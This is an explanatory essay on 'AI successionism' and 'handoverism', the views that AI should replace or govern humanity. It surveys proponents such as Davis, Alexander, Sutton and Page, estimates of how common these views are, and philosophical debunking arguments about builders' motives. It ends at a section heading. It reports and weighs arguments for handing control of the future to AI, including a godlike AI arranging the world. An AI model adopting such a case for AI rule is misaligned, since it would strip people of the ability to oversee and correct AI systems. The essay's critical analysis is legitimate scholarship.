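# Debunking the wish to hand humanity's future to AI successors

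## Who wants AI to inherit the future, and what exactly do they want?

AI successionism is the view that artificial intelligence should succeed humanity as the ruler of the future, even if this sacrifices human interests or human survival. The name comes from Andrew Critch, a researcher in AI safety, which aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Versions of the idea have circulated among technologists for at least a decade, and since 2025 it has been the subject of a symposium, some favourable essays and a fair amount of hostile press. Its opponents defend human authorship, the idea that human beings rather than AI systems should decide the course of civilization.

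Some of these opponents argue directly that AI succession would be bad or wrong. Others try to explain why anyone finds it attractive. They say that the people who build AI gain importance from the idea, or feel like parents towards their systems, or trust technological progress to lead somewhere good, or think competition makes succession unavoidable. Such an explanation becomes a debunking argument when the critic adds that these causes have nothing to do with whether the attitude is correct, so it loses support. Supporters of succession may be able to argue the same way, since the wish for humans to stay in charge also has causes.

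Attitudes toward AI succession differ a good deal, so an explanation needs to specify which one it covers. Some people welcome AI successors even if humans disappear. Others want AI to govern because they expect humans to live better under it, provided the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what is good for people. Others do not want AI rule but see no way to avoid it.

### Succession, handover and resignation

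In *Handing over humanity*, an account of her first weeks among AI people in San Francisco, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) points to Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which expresses the welcoming attitude in its purest form. Davis proposes that making our successors might itself fulfil humanity's purpose. Human beings would then be an intermediate step, a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and has no further role once the main system runs. For Davis, the displacement of humanity is part of what gives human history its point, and extinction is not a loss to be accepted reluctantly.

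Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published "Against Against Handover" in October 2026 to distinguish successionism, which he rejects, from handoverism, which he finds plausible. He defines successionism as the view that AIs should take over even if they kill humans or override their interests, and regards it as a compact description of what AI safety opposes. Handoverism is the view that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that putting aligned AI in control may serve those interests best. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, considers these definitions the cleanest available. Alexander complains that some critics treat handoverists as successionist sympathisers.

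Alexander bases his case for handover on the liberal view of government he prefers, in which the state exists to provide services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If machines provide these better, he sees no more reason to keep humans in the job than to keep them collecting rubbish. He thinks handover sounds anti-human mainly to those who see the state as the expression of a people, led by one of their own.

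Alexander then describes five arrangements, from weak to strong. The mildest is meant to prevent human tyranny. Democracy survives today, he argues, because a would-be dictator needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to hold power, and most of them believe in democratic rule. AI could replace both, so whoever commanded an army of machines could take over. Giving several officials a veto would not rule this out, because they could conspire. Alexander therefore suggests building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. Elections would continue, but they would ultimately depend on the machines' values, so he counts this as a handover. In a stronger version, an AI can run for president. In another, each citizen has an AI delegate that votes as the citizen would if they had far more time and information, and the citizen can overrule it. In the strongest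 version, which he calls "God", people who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

These proposals share a name but differ greatly in how much they leave for humans to decide. A citizen with an AI delegate still supplies the preferences and can still say no. Under "God", humanity makes only one more decision that counts. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring this last version. She objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, or where most of humanity would get to consent, and these objections apply much more strongly to "God" than to the other proposals.

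Handover can also be hard to distinguish from successionism. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest post for the research group Forethought, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He prefers this to continued human control and to locking in the values people have now. But an AI that revises its values could come to give human interests less weight than its makers did. Whether that would still be handover in Alexander's sense depends on the values the AI ends up with, and nobody can know those when the handover takes place.

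Another position is resignation to AI rule. Teslo opens her essay with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could no longer be stopped and he saw no other option after it. He most feared that everyone would die. He would apparently prefer humans to remain in charge, with AI rule second and extinction last. Many of his critics would rank the three in the same order, but they disagree with him about whether humans can still remain in charge.

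Dean Ball describes the economic reasoning behind this mood in *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published with a note that the views are his own. Suppose a company's AI systems can do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI assistance. Human managers then only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to step aside. If the same happens across the economy, humans lose their primacy without anyone having wanted that. Ball thinks many people in technology quietly accept this picture, and he says he would not call it a positive vision.

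### Who rules, and whose experience matters

One critique of successionism draws a distinction that cuts across these attitudes. "Control successionism" is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a universe with AIs but no humans or other sentient organic life could have moral worth, and might even be better than a human future.

People also differ in how much control they want AI to have. The critique accepts as reasonable the idea that AI might make new forms of government possible, for instance because people could verify that a machine official was incorruptible. It objects to the stronger idea that humans fundamentally should not make choices or judgments at all, even about their own lives.

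A person can hold either half without the other. Under Alexander's handover, humans give up much of their control, but theirs are still the lives that count. In the opposite case, people might keep control of every decision but choose, one household at a time, to leave AIs behind them instead of children, until only AIs remained.

The two halves also depend on different facts. A machine could govern well with no inner life, so someone can argue for AI control without settling whether machines are conscious. Someone arguing for a future of AIs only has to address that question, at least if they locate value in experience. If the successors felt nothing, the universe would by that standard contain nothing of value once the last humans and animals had died. Even someone who is confident that AIs can have experiences, and that such a future would be worth something, need not want it in place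 of a human one, though Davis does.

### The people behind the label

The best-known clash over succession took place in 2015 at a birthday party for Elon Musk, where Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled the exchange in his book *Life 3.0*, and Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats it. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought that humans should let digital minds take over, and when Musk disagreed, Page accused him of "speciesism", meaning favouring his own species because it is his own. The evidence is second-hand, and Futurism says only that Page may be a proponent. Musk has since moved some way towards accepting the outcome he then opposed.

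Page's accusation against Musk resembles the explanations that critics now give for successionism. Page attributed Musk's view to a loyalty that, in Page's opinion, gave no reason to hold it. Each side can accuse the other of partiality, which is giving extra weight to one's own group or creations because they are one's own. Successionists can accuse humans who favour humans, and their critics can accuse builders who favour what they have built.

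Ten years later, in September 2025, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI there, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and said there might be better carriers, and the audience applauded loudly.

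Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to make humans into something more capable and hope to keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then control both its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group of humans to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company didn't think a merger was necessary. He said that because the AIs were trained on human writing, the human spirit would live on in a sense, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving.

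In an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price called people who want AI to inherit the future "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes passages from the essay. Price first came across the attitude in a post by Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Sutton compares AIs to children and told Price that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

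"Cheerful" is a fair description of these people's tone, unlike that of Teslo's gloomy laboratory builder, but several of them express something closer to permission than desire. The researcher at the symposium was okay with human extinction. Teslo has overheard others say that it would be acceptable if something better took our place. Sutton denies that a certain objection has force. None of these statements expresses a longing for the end of humanity, as Davis's cosmic vocation arguably does. A critic would explain such a longing by a motive, such as pride or hope, but to explain why someone is untroubled, the critic has to show why an attachment that most people seem to have is weak or missing, or why someone who has it sets it aside.

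### How common are these attitudes?

Nobody knows precisely how common successionism is, and impressions conflict. Vox reports that it is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Teslo writes that it does not seem popular or common, even in San Francisco, and that most people she meets want humanity to survive. Faggella, who organized the symposium, told Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who argued there for keeping AI a tool, that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella was right, the view is rare almost everywhere.

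The two impressions may still be compatible, because a small group can matter a great deal if its members build the AI systems. But guest lists are weak evidence for even this. Carson's presence shows that guests did not have to agree to be invited, and employees of Anthropic or xAI do not speak for their companies by attending an event.

The most widely circulated figure is Teslo's estimate, reported by Parekh, that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. Teslo based the estimate on conversations and had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote, so the people she talked to are not a representative sample. "Some version" also includes both people who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence in charge and people who are resigned to one as a way to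 avoid something worse. So the estimate does not measure how many people want a handover. It also does not mean that a third of AI safety researchers would accept the end of humanity, which handoverism is by definition meant to avoid.

People at the laboratories have also objected to the description. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of the dispute as of early December 2026, lists the prominent researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among those who reject handover. Barak's reason is that humans should use AI monitoring to stay in control. In November, Axios had reported, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI executives were speaking out against an opinion said to be widespread at Anthropic, that people should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge. Mowshowitz thinks the report largely repeats a line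 spread by OpenAI, a competitor, and points out that anyone who uses an AI to write code has already given it some decisions.

He believes most companies know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, more people are working towards handover than endorse it.

No representative survey appears to have asked AI researchers or the general public whether AI should succeed humanity. The largest survey of researchers when it appeared, in January 2024, drew answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a forecast doesn't show whether respondents would welcome or dread that outcome. Critch has published probabilities for the ways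 humanity might die out, with successionism among the possible causes, but he doesn't estimate how many people hold that view. Online discussions also include the claim, with no survey cited, that 5 to 10 percent of people in AI development would find replacement acceptable. Samuel supposes that the average person would find the symposium's answers repugnant, which is very likely right, though she cites no poll.

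### Does the word leave people out?

Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term conceals a larger group. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for what they regard as the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley, and argues that most people who hold it want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species. Many of these people reject AI successionism because they want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Successionists, by contrast, would accept entirely new beings that displace us. Torres sees both groups as favouring human extinction, and argues that journalists who report only on successionists give readers the impression that everyone else in the industry is on humanity's side.

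The point about classification is sound. A definition based on AI succeeding humanity does not clearly cover a person who plans to become software, and Samuel spent his evening on the hotel balcony with people of both kinds.

Torres's stronger claim, that such people favour extinction, also assumes that ordinary humans would not survive alongside posthumans. Torres acknowledges a "coexistence view", on which they would, but dismisses it as implausible because posthumans would have no use for people who consume resources and contribute nothing, so the old species would die out. Someone who doubts this prediction can want posthumans without wanting extinction. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, who has said that humans must merge with machines to survive, and Amodei, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei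 would probably never say in public that the species should die out. On the evidence Torres gives, both men might sincerely hope for coexistence and be wrong about how likely it is.

The people Torres has in mind also differ from successionists in what they stand to gain. Someone who hopes to upload his mind expects to still exist afterwards, so a desire to live longer and be more capable is enough to explain his wish. A successionist who expects to be replaced has no such stake, which is partly why critics have looked for hidden motives.

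### What the explanations are meant to explain

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit's essay on how such ideas spread, starts from the observation that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about. Kulveit expects ideologies to arise that relieve the strain by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic, inevitable, or some combination of these. The main causal explanations of successionism fit this pattern. Pride in important work, parental feeling towards made minds and faith in progress would each make replacement look desirable or heroic. These explanations apply mainly to successionists, who welcome AI successors, or at least do not mind them, even if humans disappear. Fatalism about competition would make replacement look inevitable, and this explanation applies mainly to the resigned. The explanations are less relevant to handoverists, who may also be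 proud or fatalistic but whose position appeals openly to human interests. A critic of that position has to show that AI rule would serve those interests badly.

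## When does explaining where an attitude came from count against it?

Suppose a critic is right that a man welcomes AI successors mainly because he builds AI and the idea makes his work look important. The man can answer that people often reach true conclusions for unflattering reasons, so the critic should find a fault in the view itself. *The Archimedean Urge* suggests that much of twentieth-century intellectual history could be told as a war between people who traced ideas to their origins and people like Karl Popper and Leo Strauss, who thought that origins had no bearing on truth. Several recent philosophers take a middle position, that an origin counts against a belief in some cases and that we can say which.

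### The causal premise and the epistemic premise

The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives all such arguments one form, in which S is a person, p is something she believes, and X is whatever brought her to believe it:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

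An off-track cause would have produced a belief whether or not the belief was correct. Kahane's simplest case is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. How the coin lands doesn't depend on the truth, so she learns nothing from it. Most off-track causes are less random. Kahane also imagines a doting mother who admires everything her son does and would admire the opposite just as much, so her praise is no evidence that he has behaved well.

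For the AI builder, p might be the claim that it would be good for AI to replace humanity, and X might be pride. The critic needs to show both that pride explains why the builder believes this and that pride would have led him to believe it even if replacement were a catastrophe. Even if pride is a bad guide to whether replacement would be good, that doesn't count against the builder's view if he formed it some other way.

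The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some off-track causes in its history. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. That doesn't count against the theory. The debunker has to show that the off-track cause shaped the belief so heavily that nothing truth-tracking could have played a part. If pride only drew the builder's attention to AI succession, and he then judged the idea on its merits, the premise fails.

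The debunking argument also fails if pride produced the belief but good reasons now sustain it. Someone can adopt a view out of pride, go looking for arguments, and find sound ones. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, in which the same off-track motive also decides which arguments the person finds convincing. The two can look identical to an observer, since in both cases the person offers arguments sincerely.

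Kahane notes that, on some theories of justification, an off-track influence doesn't make a belief unjustified until the believer learns of it. Once she does, she can't reasonably hold the belief as she did before. Philosophers call such a discovery an undermining defeater, meaning that it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief.

### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

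Someone who believes that it is raining in Lisbon only because of a coin toss has no justification for the belief, but it may well be raining there. Kahane therefore calls debunking arguments purely negative. They can show that a person is not justified in believing a claim, and at most they make its denial look better by comparison. A critic who debunked every successionist's belief would still not have shown that AI succession would be bad. That would take a first-order argument, which is about whether succession would be good or right rather than why people believe it would be. Debunking can also undermine both sides of a dispute.

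The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the cause of a belief as if it were a flaw in the reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have suffered from hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Somebody suggested that his theory of alienation came from the disease. Even if it did, a reader who wants to reject the theory still has to find something wrong with what Marx wrote. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* cites a cruder example, a newspaper headline to the effect that a woman's belief in God is just a chemical reaction. Her doctor's belief that she has a brain is also a chemical reaction, so that description alone doesn't count against her belief.

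Kahane's schema avoids the fallacy because of its epistemic premise. All beliefs have causes, and the debunker objects to this one because its cause is unconnected with the truth. He concludes only that this person's belief is unjustified, which leaves open whether anybody could be justified in holding it.

Kahane thinks the critic has reason to examine the builder's motives, and not just assess his arguments, because arguments about value soon run out. People defend some value judgments by appeal to others, but in the end they rely on intuition, on how a case strikes them. Someone might say that a universe full of happy machines just seems as good to him as one with people in it, which gives the critic no argument to assess. If the critic can show that vanity produced the intuition, little is left to support the judgment. Kahane doubts that there is then much point in looking for other support,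 since we usually look for further support for a claim because we already have some reason to think it is true.

Debunking also affects how much weight agreement deserves. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit on the common preference for a greater pain in the past over a lesser pain in the future. Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of this preference left open whether it was justified, but meant that its popularity couldn't count in its favour, since people would have it whether or not it was justified. Agreement can also arise through selection. Many philosophers reject the theory that only pleasure is good in itself because of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience one likes. Tim Mulgan, whom Kahane cites, points out that many undergraduates are unmoved by the example, and that few of them become philosophers. Selection might similarly explain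 why a room of AI researchers applauds the idea of succession, if people who find the idea repellent tend to choose other work.

### Oxford, Harvard and the discovery of an influence

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described an influence of this kind from his own past in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture published in 2000. In 1961 he could choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate work. One of his teachers in Montreal pressed him to go to Harvard, but he chose Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask of every claim whether it was analytic or synthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates the difference with two sentences. "Pediatricians are doctors" is analytic because it is true by virtue of what the words mean, while "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic because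 its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have.

In his second year at Oxford, Cohen read a paper by Harvard's W. V. O. Quine, who denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to believe something merely because he wanted to. He worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. Later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and he couldn't put this down to chance. Students at each university had heard the case from teachers they knew, and that personal contact made it more persuasive. If Cohen had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. As he says, his having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

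The example is uncomfortable because Cohen had considered the other side's arguments, as a careful person should. But the people at Harvard had considered his side's arguments too, and he had no reason to think they had done so any less well. He contrasts this with someone who grew up believing that the earth is round. That person would believe it was flat if he had grown up among flat-earthers, but he needn't worry, because his evidence is overwhelmingly better than theirs.

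Cohen turned the worry into an argument that starts from the premise that it is irrational to believe p rather than a rival claim q when you know you lack good reason to prefer p. You lack such a reason when you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe q. Many people, if pressed, would admit that they differ from their rivals because of upbringing, not better grounds. It would follow that a great many religious, political and philosophical beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, and Martijn Boot, in a reply also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, maintains that it is fallacious. Even if it were sound, it would discredit so many beliefs that it would give little reason to single out successionism.

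*You just believe that because* (Roger White, 2010) argues, on Katia Vavova's reading in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), that discoveries like Cohen's have sceptical force only because of other sources of doubt, above all disagreement. Cohen should be bothered that intelligent people who knew the same arguments came down on the other side. White tests this with a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that any it had would side with Quine. White grants that Cohen still has a problem, but thinks it is still a problem about informed people disagreeing with him.

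Vavova disagrees. A dictator who brainwashed everybody would leave no dissenters, but his subjects would still have reason to distrust their beliefs if they found out. She thinks disagreement and suspicious origins can both give someone evidence that they have made a mistake. In her main example, you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell you that the video shown to half the participants contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They can't say which group you were in. You may have judged the data correctly. But you can't reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been in the half that saw no cues, because that reasoning assumes what is now in doubt.

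For all the experimenter knows, she might also have fallen under such an influence at some time. She doesn't need to lose confidence over this bare possibility, but you have a 50 percent chance of having been influenced. Vavova's rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that you set aside the disputed belief and the arguments for it while you judge how reliable you are.

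By this rule, Cohen should have become less confident. Setting aside the analytic/synthetic distinction, he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, but one of them was teaching its students a false belief, and the mistake could as easily have been his. He could have kept his view if Quine had been a spellbinding teacher and Quine's Oxford counterpart, A. J. Ayer, a dull one. Cohen would then have had reason to think charisma was more likely to have misled the Harvard students, and that reason would not have depended on who was right about analytic truth.

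Vavova's rule is milder than another that people easily slip into, which requires you to give up a belief unless you can show independently that you are reliable. White worried that this demand leads to general scepticism, since nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on some of them, and concluded that people must sometimes trust their own reasoning without an independent check. Vavova thinks her rule avoids both the scepticism and the question-begging because it applies only when there is actual evidence of error.

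An AI researcher who learns only that his job has influenced his opinion of AI successors can therefore keep that opinion, since almost everyone's job influences their opinions. But suppose he learned that researchers who move from AI companies to universities tend to lose their enthusiasm for succession within a year, without encountering new arguments or evidence there. He would then be in Cohen's position, and he should be less sure of his opinion unless he had a separate reason to think that companies are the better place to judge succession.

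Evidence this clear is rare, and most explanations of successionism are closer to informed guesses. Seyed Mohammad Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes similar "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief gives a person cause for worry but does not justify dropping the belief. He argues that it can still give them a practical reason to look into the question again.

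### Partial debunking

Kahane's schema gives a yes-or-no answer, but attitudes usually have several causes. He allows for this when he discusses evolution. If evolution influenced some value judgments more than others, and we could roughly tell how much, the right response would be a "proportional lowering of justification". Simple probability theory shows how this could work.

Suppose that in a share d of people an off-track cause decides whether they come to favour AI succession, while the rest decide by evidence and reflection. Let a be the chance that someone who reflects comes to favour it if the view is correct, and b the chance that she does so if it is incorrect. The off-track cause produces the attitude with chance q in either case, which is what makes it off-track. Now we meet someone who favours succession. How much evidence does that give us that the view is correct? The usual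 measure is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable her attitude is if the view is correct than if it isn't:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − d)a + dq] / [(1 − d)b + dq]

Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and q = 0.5. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured such quantities for successionism. The last column of the table shows how confident someone should be if they started at 50 percent and had no other evidence.

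| Off-track share d | Likelihood ratio | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 2.64 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 1.35 | 57.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

With no off-track influence, her attitude is four times as probable if the view is correct as it is if the view is wrong. When the off-track cause accounts for half the cases, the ratio falls to (0.4 + 0.25) / (0.1 + 0.25), or about 1.86, so the attitude is much weaker evidence but still counts for the view. Only when the off-track cause accounts for every case does the ratio fall to 1, making the attitude no evidence either way. The ratio never falls below 1 as long as reflection is at all reliable (a is larger than b), so an off-track cause can't turn someone's support for succession into evidence against it.

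The strength of the cause matters as well as its reach. With d still at 0.5, the ratio drops to about 1.55 if the off-track cause almost always produces the attitude (q = 0.9). If it seldom does (q = 0.1), the ratio is 3, because most people who favour succession will then have reached that view by reflection.

The model crudely sorts people into those who reflect and those who don't, but most people are a mix of the two. For a single person, d is only a rough measure of how much of the attitude the off-track cause explains. The formula also covers only one kind of evidence, the fact that somebody finds the view convincing. If that person can argue for the view, the argument's premises have to be judged on their merits, whatever value of d applies to her.

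### What changes when the target is a wish

So far the discussion has been about a belief, but many of the attitudes that critics want to explain are wishes, which are neither true nor false. Cohen observed that people readily accept that the past has shaped their feelings, but are more disturbed to learn that it has shaped their beliefs, because that casts doubt on whether the beliefs are rational. A woman who longs to return to the village where she grew up knows that she would long for another village if she had grown up there. She never thought hers was the best village, so knowing this doesn't undermine her longing.

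Debunking can still weaken the case for AI successors at three points. One is the value judgment behind the wish. Parfit held that an attitude with an evolutionary origin may or may not be justified. Kahane accepts that debunking doesn't show that the attitude is unjustified, but he points out that it can undermine the belief that the attitude is justified, particularly when only intuition supports that belief. This problem affects successionists but not the woman with the village, because successionists generally think that AI *should* inherit the future, or at least that it would be no great loss if it did, and they expect other people to take these judgments seriously. A man who said only that he personally would enjoy seeing machines take over would avoid this kind of debunking, but he would give nobody else a reason to go along with him.

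Wishes also depend on factual beliefs. Someone may want AI successors because he believes they will be conscious, or accept them because he believes nobody can stop their arrival. Kahane's schema applies to such beliefs without adjustment, since they are true or false. If wishful thinking produced the belief that machines will have rich inner lives, that belief no longer supports the wish for them to replace us.

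The remaining way to challenge the wish is to show its holder where it came from and see whether he still stands by it. A medical student might realize that he wants to be a surgeon only because his father wanted it. He hasn't learned that he was wrong about surgery, but he may still give it up because he doesn't want to live by his father's ambitions. Another student might make the same discovery and not mind. The moral philosopher Roger Crisp, whom Kahane quotes, recommends asking such questions about one's intuitions, for example whether they are a product of upbringing or rest on one's likes and dislikes. People who ask these questions about their wishes can reasonably respond in different ways. A builder who learns that he wants AI to inherit the earth because it would make him a historic figure may feel ashamed and drop the wish, or he may accept that motive and keep it.

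People who are merely untroubled by succession can be challenged on the same points. Their calm may rest on the judgment that nothing important would disappear, or on a factual belief that machines will carry on human culture. They may or may not be happy with their calm once they see where it came from.

### Is there a truth for values to track?

The epistemic premise raises a further difficulty when the target is a value judgment. A cause can be off-track only if there is a truth that it fails to track. Moral realists think there is one, because they hold that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, independently of what anybody thinks or wants. Kahane calls a similar position objectivism. Anti-realists think that values depend in some way on the attitudes of those who hold them. Kahane points out that debunkers usually assume realism without noticing. He says that an anti-realist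 critic of utilitarianism such as Bernard Williams had no reason to be impressed by arguments that evolution had led people's moral intuitions away from the moral facts.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street used debunking to argue against realism about value. She argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. Creatures that judge their lives worth preserving, for example, tend to leave more descendants than creatures that cherish death. A realist must explain how this influence relates to the independent truth about value. He can claim that selection pushed our ancestors towards that truth, which Street considers a poor scientific claim. If he says instead that there is no relation, then our value judgments are, as Kahane quotes her, "in all likelihood mostly off track". Street finds that conclusion too implausible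 to accept, so she gives up realism. Richard Joyce, who independently developed a similar argument, accepts the sceptical conclusion that our moral beliefs are unjustified. He thinks people who make moral claims do mean them to be objectively true, although we might keep our moral beliefs as useful fictions.

Realists have replied in several ways. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* denies that a purely scientific history of our moral beliefs would be complete. If people sometimes hold a moral belief because they have recognized a good reason for it, a history that mentions only genes and social pressures leaves something out, as would the same kind of explanation of why competent mathematicians believe their theorems. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the off-track causes are the only ones, but a realist who relies on it must still explain how people recognize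 moral reasons. Justis Koon (2021), in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, acknowledges that the epistemic principles behind Street's and Joyce's arguments have also met serious challenges, and then attempts a repair.

Realism lets critics of successionism say that pride led the builder away from the truth about whether humanity should survive. But once they treat a value judgment as suspect because its cause was unrelated to moral truth, they have to ask how many other judgments have causes of that kind. Kahane expects that very many do, including the judgment that pain is bad, and he doubts that anyone can use evolutionary debunking against only some value judgments, as Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have tried to do. A narrower charge, such as vanity, casts doubt on fewer judgments, because vanity did not produce most of what people value.

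An anti-realist critic avoids that danger but can prove less. He may ask whether the wish for AI successors fits with the rest of what the builder cares about, and whether the builder would keep it after honest reflection. If the wish came from vanity and the builder despises vanity in others, he has a reason of his own to distrust it. Otherwise, the critic has no further objection to the wish's origin. The two critics can still agree about the factual beliefs, because whether machines will be conscious, or whether a halt to AI development is possible, doesn't depend on anyone's theory of value.

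### Four questions for a debunker

An attitude's origins can also count in its favour. Neil Sinclair notes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* that some philosophers think an evolutionary account of morality vindicates moral claims, while others think it undermines them. So a critic of successionism can't just name a cause of it, but must also answer four questions.

1. Is the cause real? A story about pride or fear may be plausible and still be wrong. It would help to know whether people who have more of the supposed motive are more likely to hold the attitude, and why others with the same motive reject it.
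2. Does it explain most of the attitude? If the person would think much the same without it, or if the cause only drew his attention to the subject, he has little reason to change his mind.
3. Is it off-track? The critic has to show that the cause would have produced the attitude even if the attitude were mistaken. Building AI for a living may make people vain about it, but it also teaches them things about AI that outsiders don't know.
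4. Does the holder have independent reasons? They have to be reasons that he finds convincing for some other cause than the one under suspicion. If he has them, the critic must answer them with first-order arguments.

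## Do builders want AI successors because it makes their work important?

People who build AI have at least two self-serving reasons to welcome AI successors. One is prestige, since the makers of humanity's heir would hold a higher place in history than the makers of any ordinary product. The other is relief from guilt. Someone who believes his work may end humanity, but continues it, finds it hard to think of himself as a good person. He can restore his self-image by deciding that this end would be good.

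A builder can want prestige without feeling guilty, and he may think the danger is small. Relief from guilt tempts only a builder who takes the danger seriously and feels responsible for it. If nobody could ever find out who had built the successor, a builder who wanted fame would lose his reason for liking the idea, but a guilty one would need his justification as much as before.

### What builders gain by promising transcendence

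*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, draws on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers to study the hope that people will one day upload their minds into machines and live forever. He thinks this hope follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, with technological evolution in place of God. His publisher claims that this hope has influenced funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation and helped make robotics and AI research a priority. If so, roboticists who promise such a future improve their field's chances of funding.

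Much of the evidence in Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) concerns publicity. In 1978 the roboticist Hans Moravec published his first piece on mind uploading in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine. By 2009 *Rolling Stone* was profiling the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had made similar ideas famous, and the Tribeca Film Festival had chosen a film about him, one of 24 selected from more than 2,200 submissions. Backers had also funded a Singularity University in California. Geraci argues that authors like Moravec and Kurzweil, who mostly reject God, gain cultural authority by using religious themes of salvation. Geraci also argues that a public which accepts their story accepts particular reasons for funding robotics.

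This shows that a roboticist can benefit from making such promises, and so has a reason to make them, but not that he believes them for that reason, since someone who sincerely believes them may also become famous. Moravec and Kurzweil also promised that human beings would join the machines and live forever, and an audience that likes that idea may not like the idea of being replaced. Open successionism now seems to hurt a person's public standing somewhat. Guests at Faggella's symposium spoke to a reporter who had agreed not to name them, and Anthropic's chief executive denied even the milder charge of wanting to cede decisions to AI.

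Successionism may still bring prestige among colleagues. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore quotes Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, as saying that many AI researchers complain that people are too attached to their own species. Among these researchers, someone could earn respect by seeming free of that attachment. Lanier also says that few people believe in successionism, though some of them are in very influential positions.

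Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that ambition alone doesn't make builders want AI successors. Japanese roboticists presumably want recognition as much as American ones do, but Geraci finds that their work has a different religious background. Shinto priests often performed rites when factories introduced early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci sees both as ways of giving robots a place in a sacred world that people already share. He describes public culture and did not survey engineers, but if he is right, the wish for prestige can lead to successionism only when combined with a local story about machines.

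Builders who want prestige also have little reason to prefer succession to other great achievements. The maker of an AI that cured most diseases and stayed under human control would be at least as famous as the maker of a successor, and would still have people around to remember him.

### How successionism could relieve guilt

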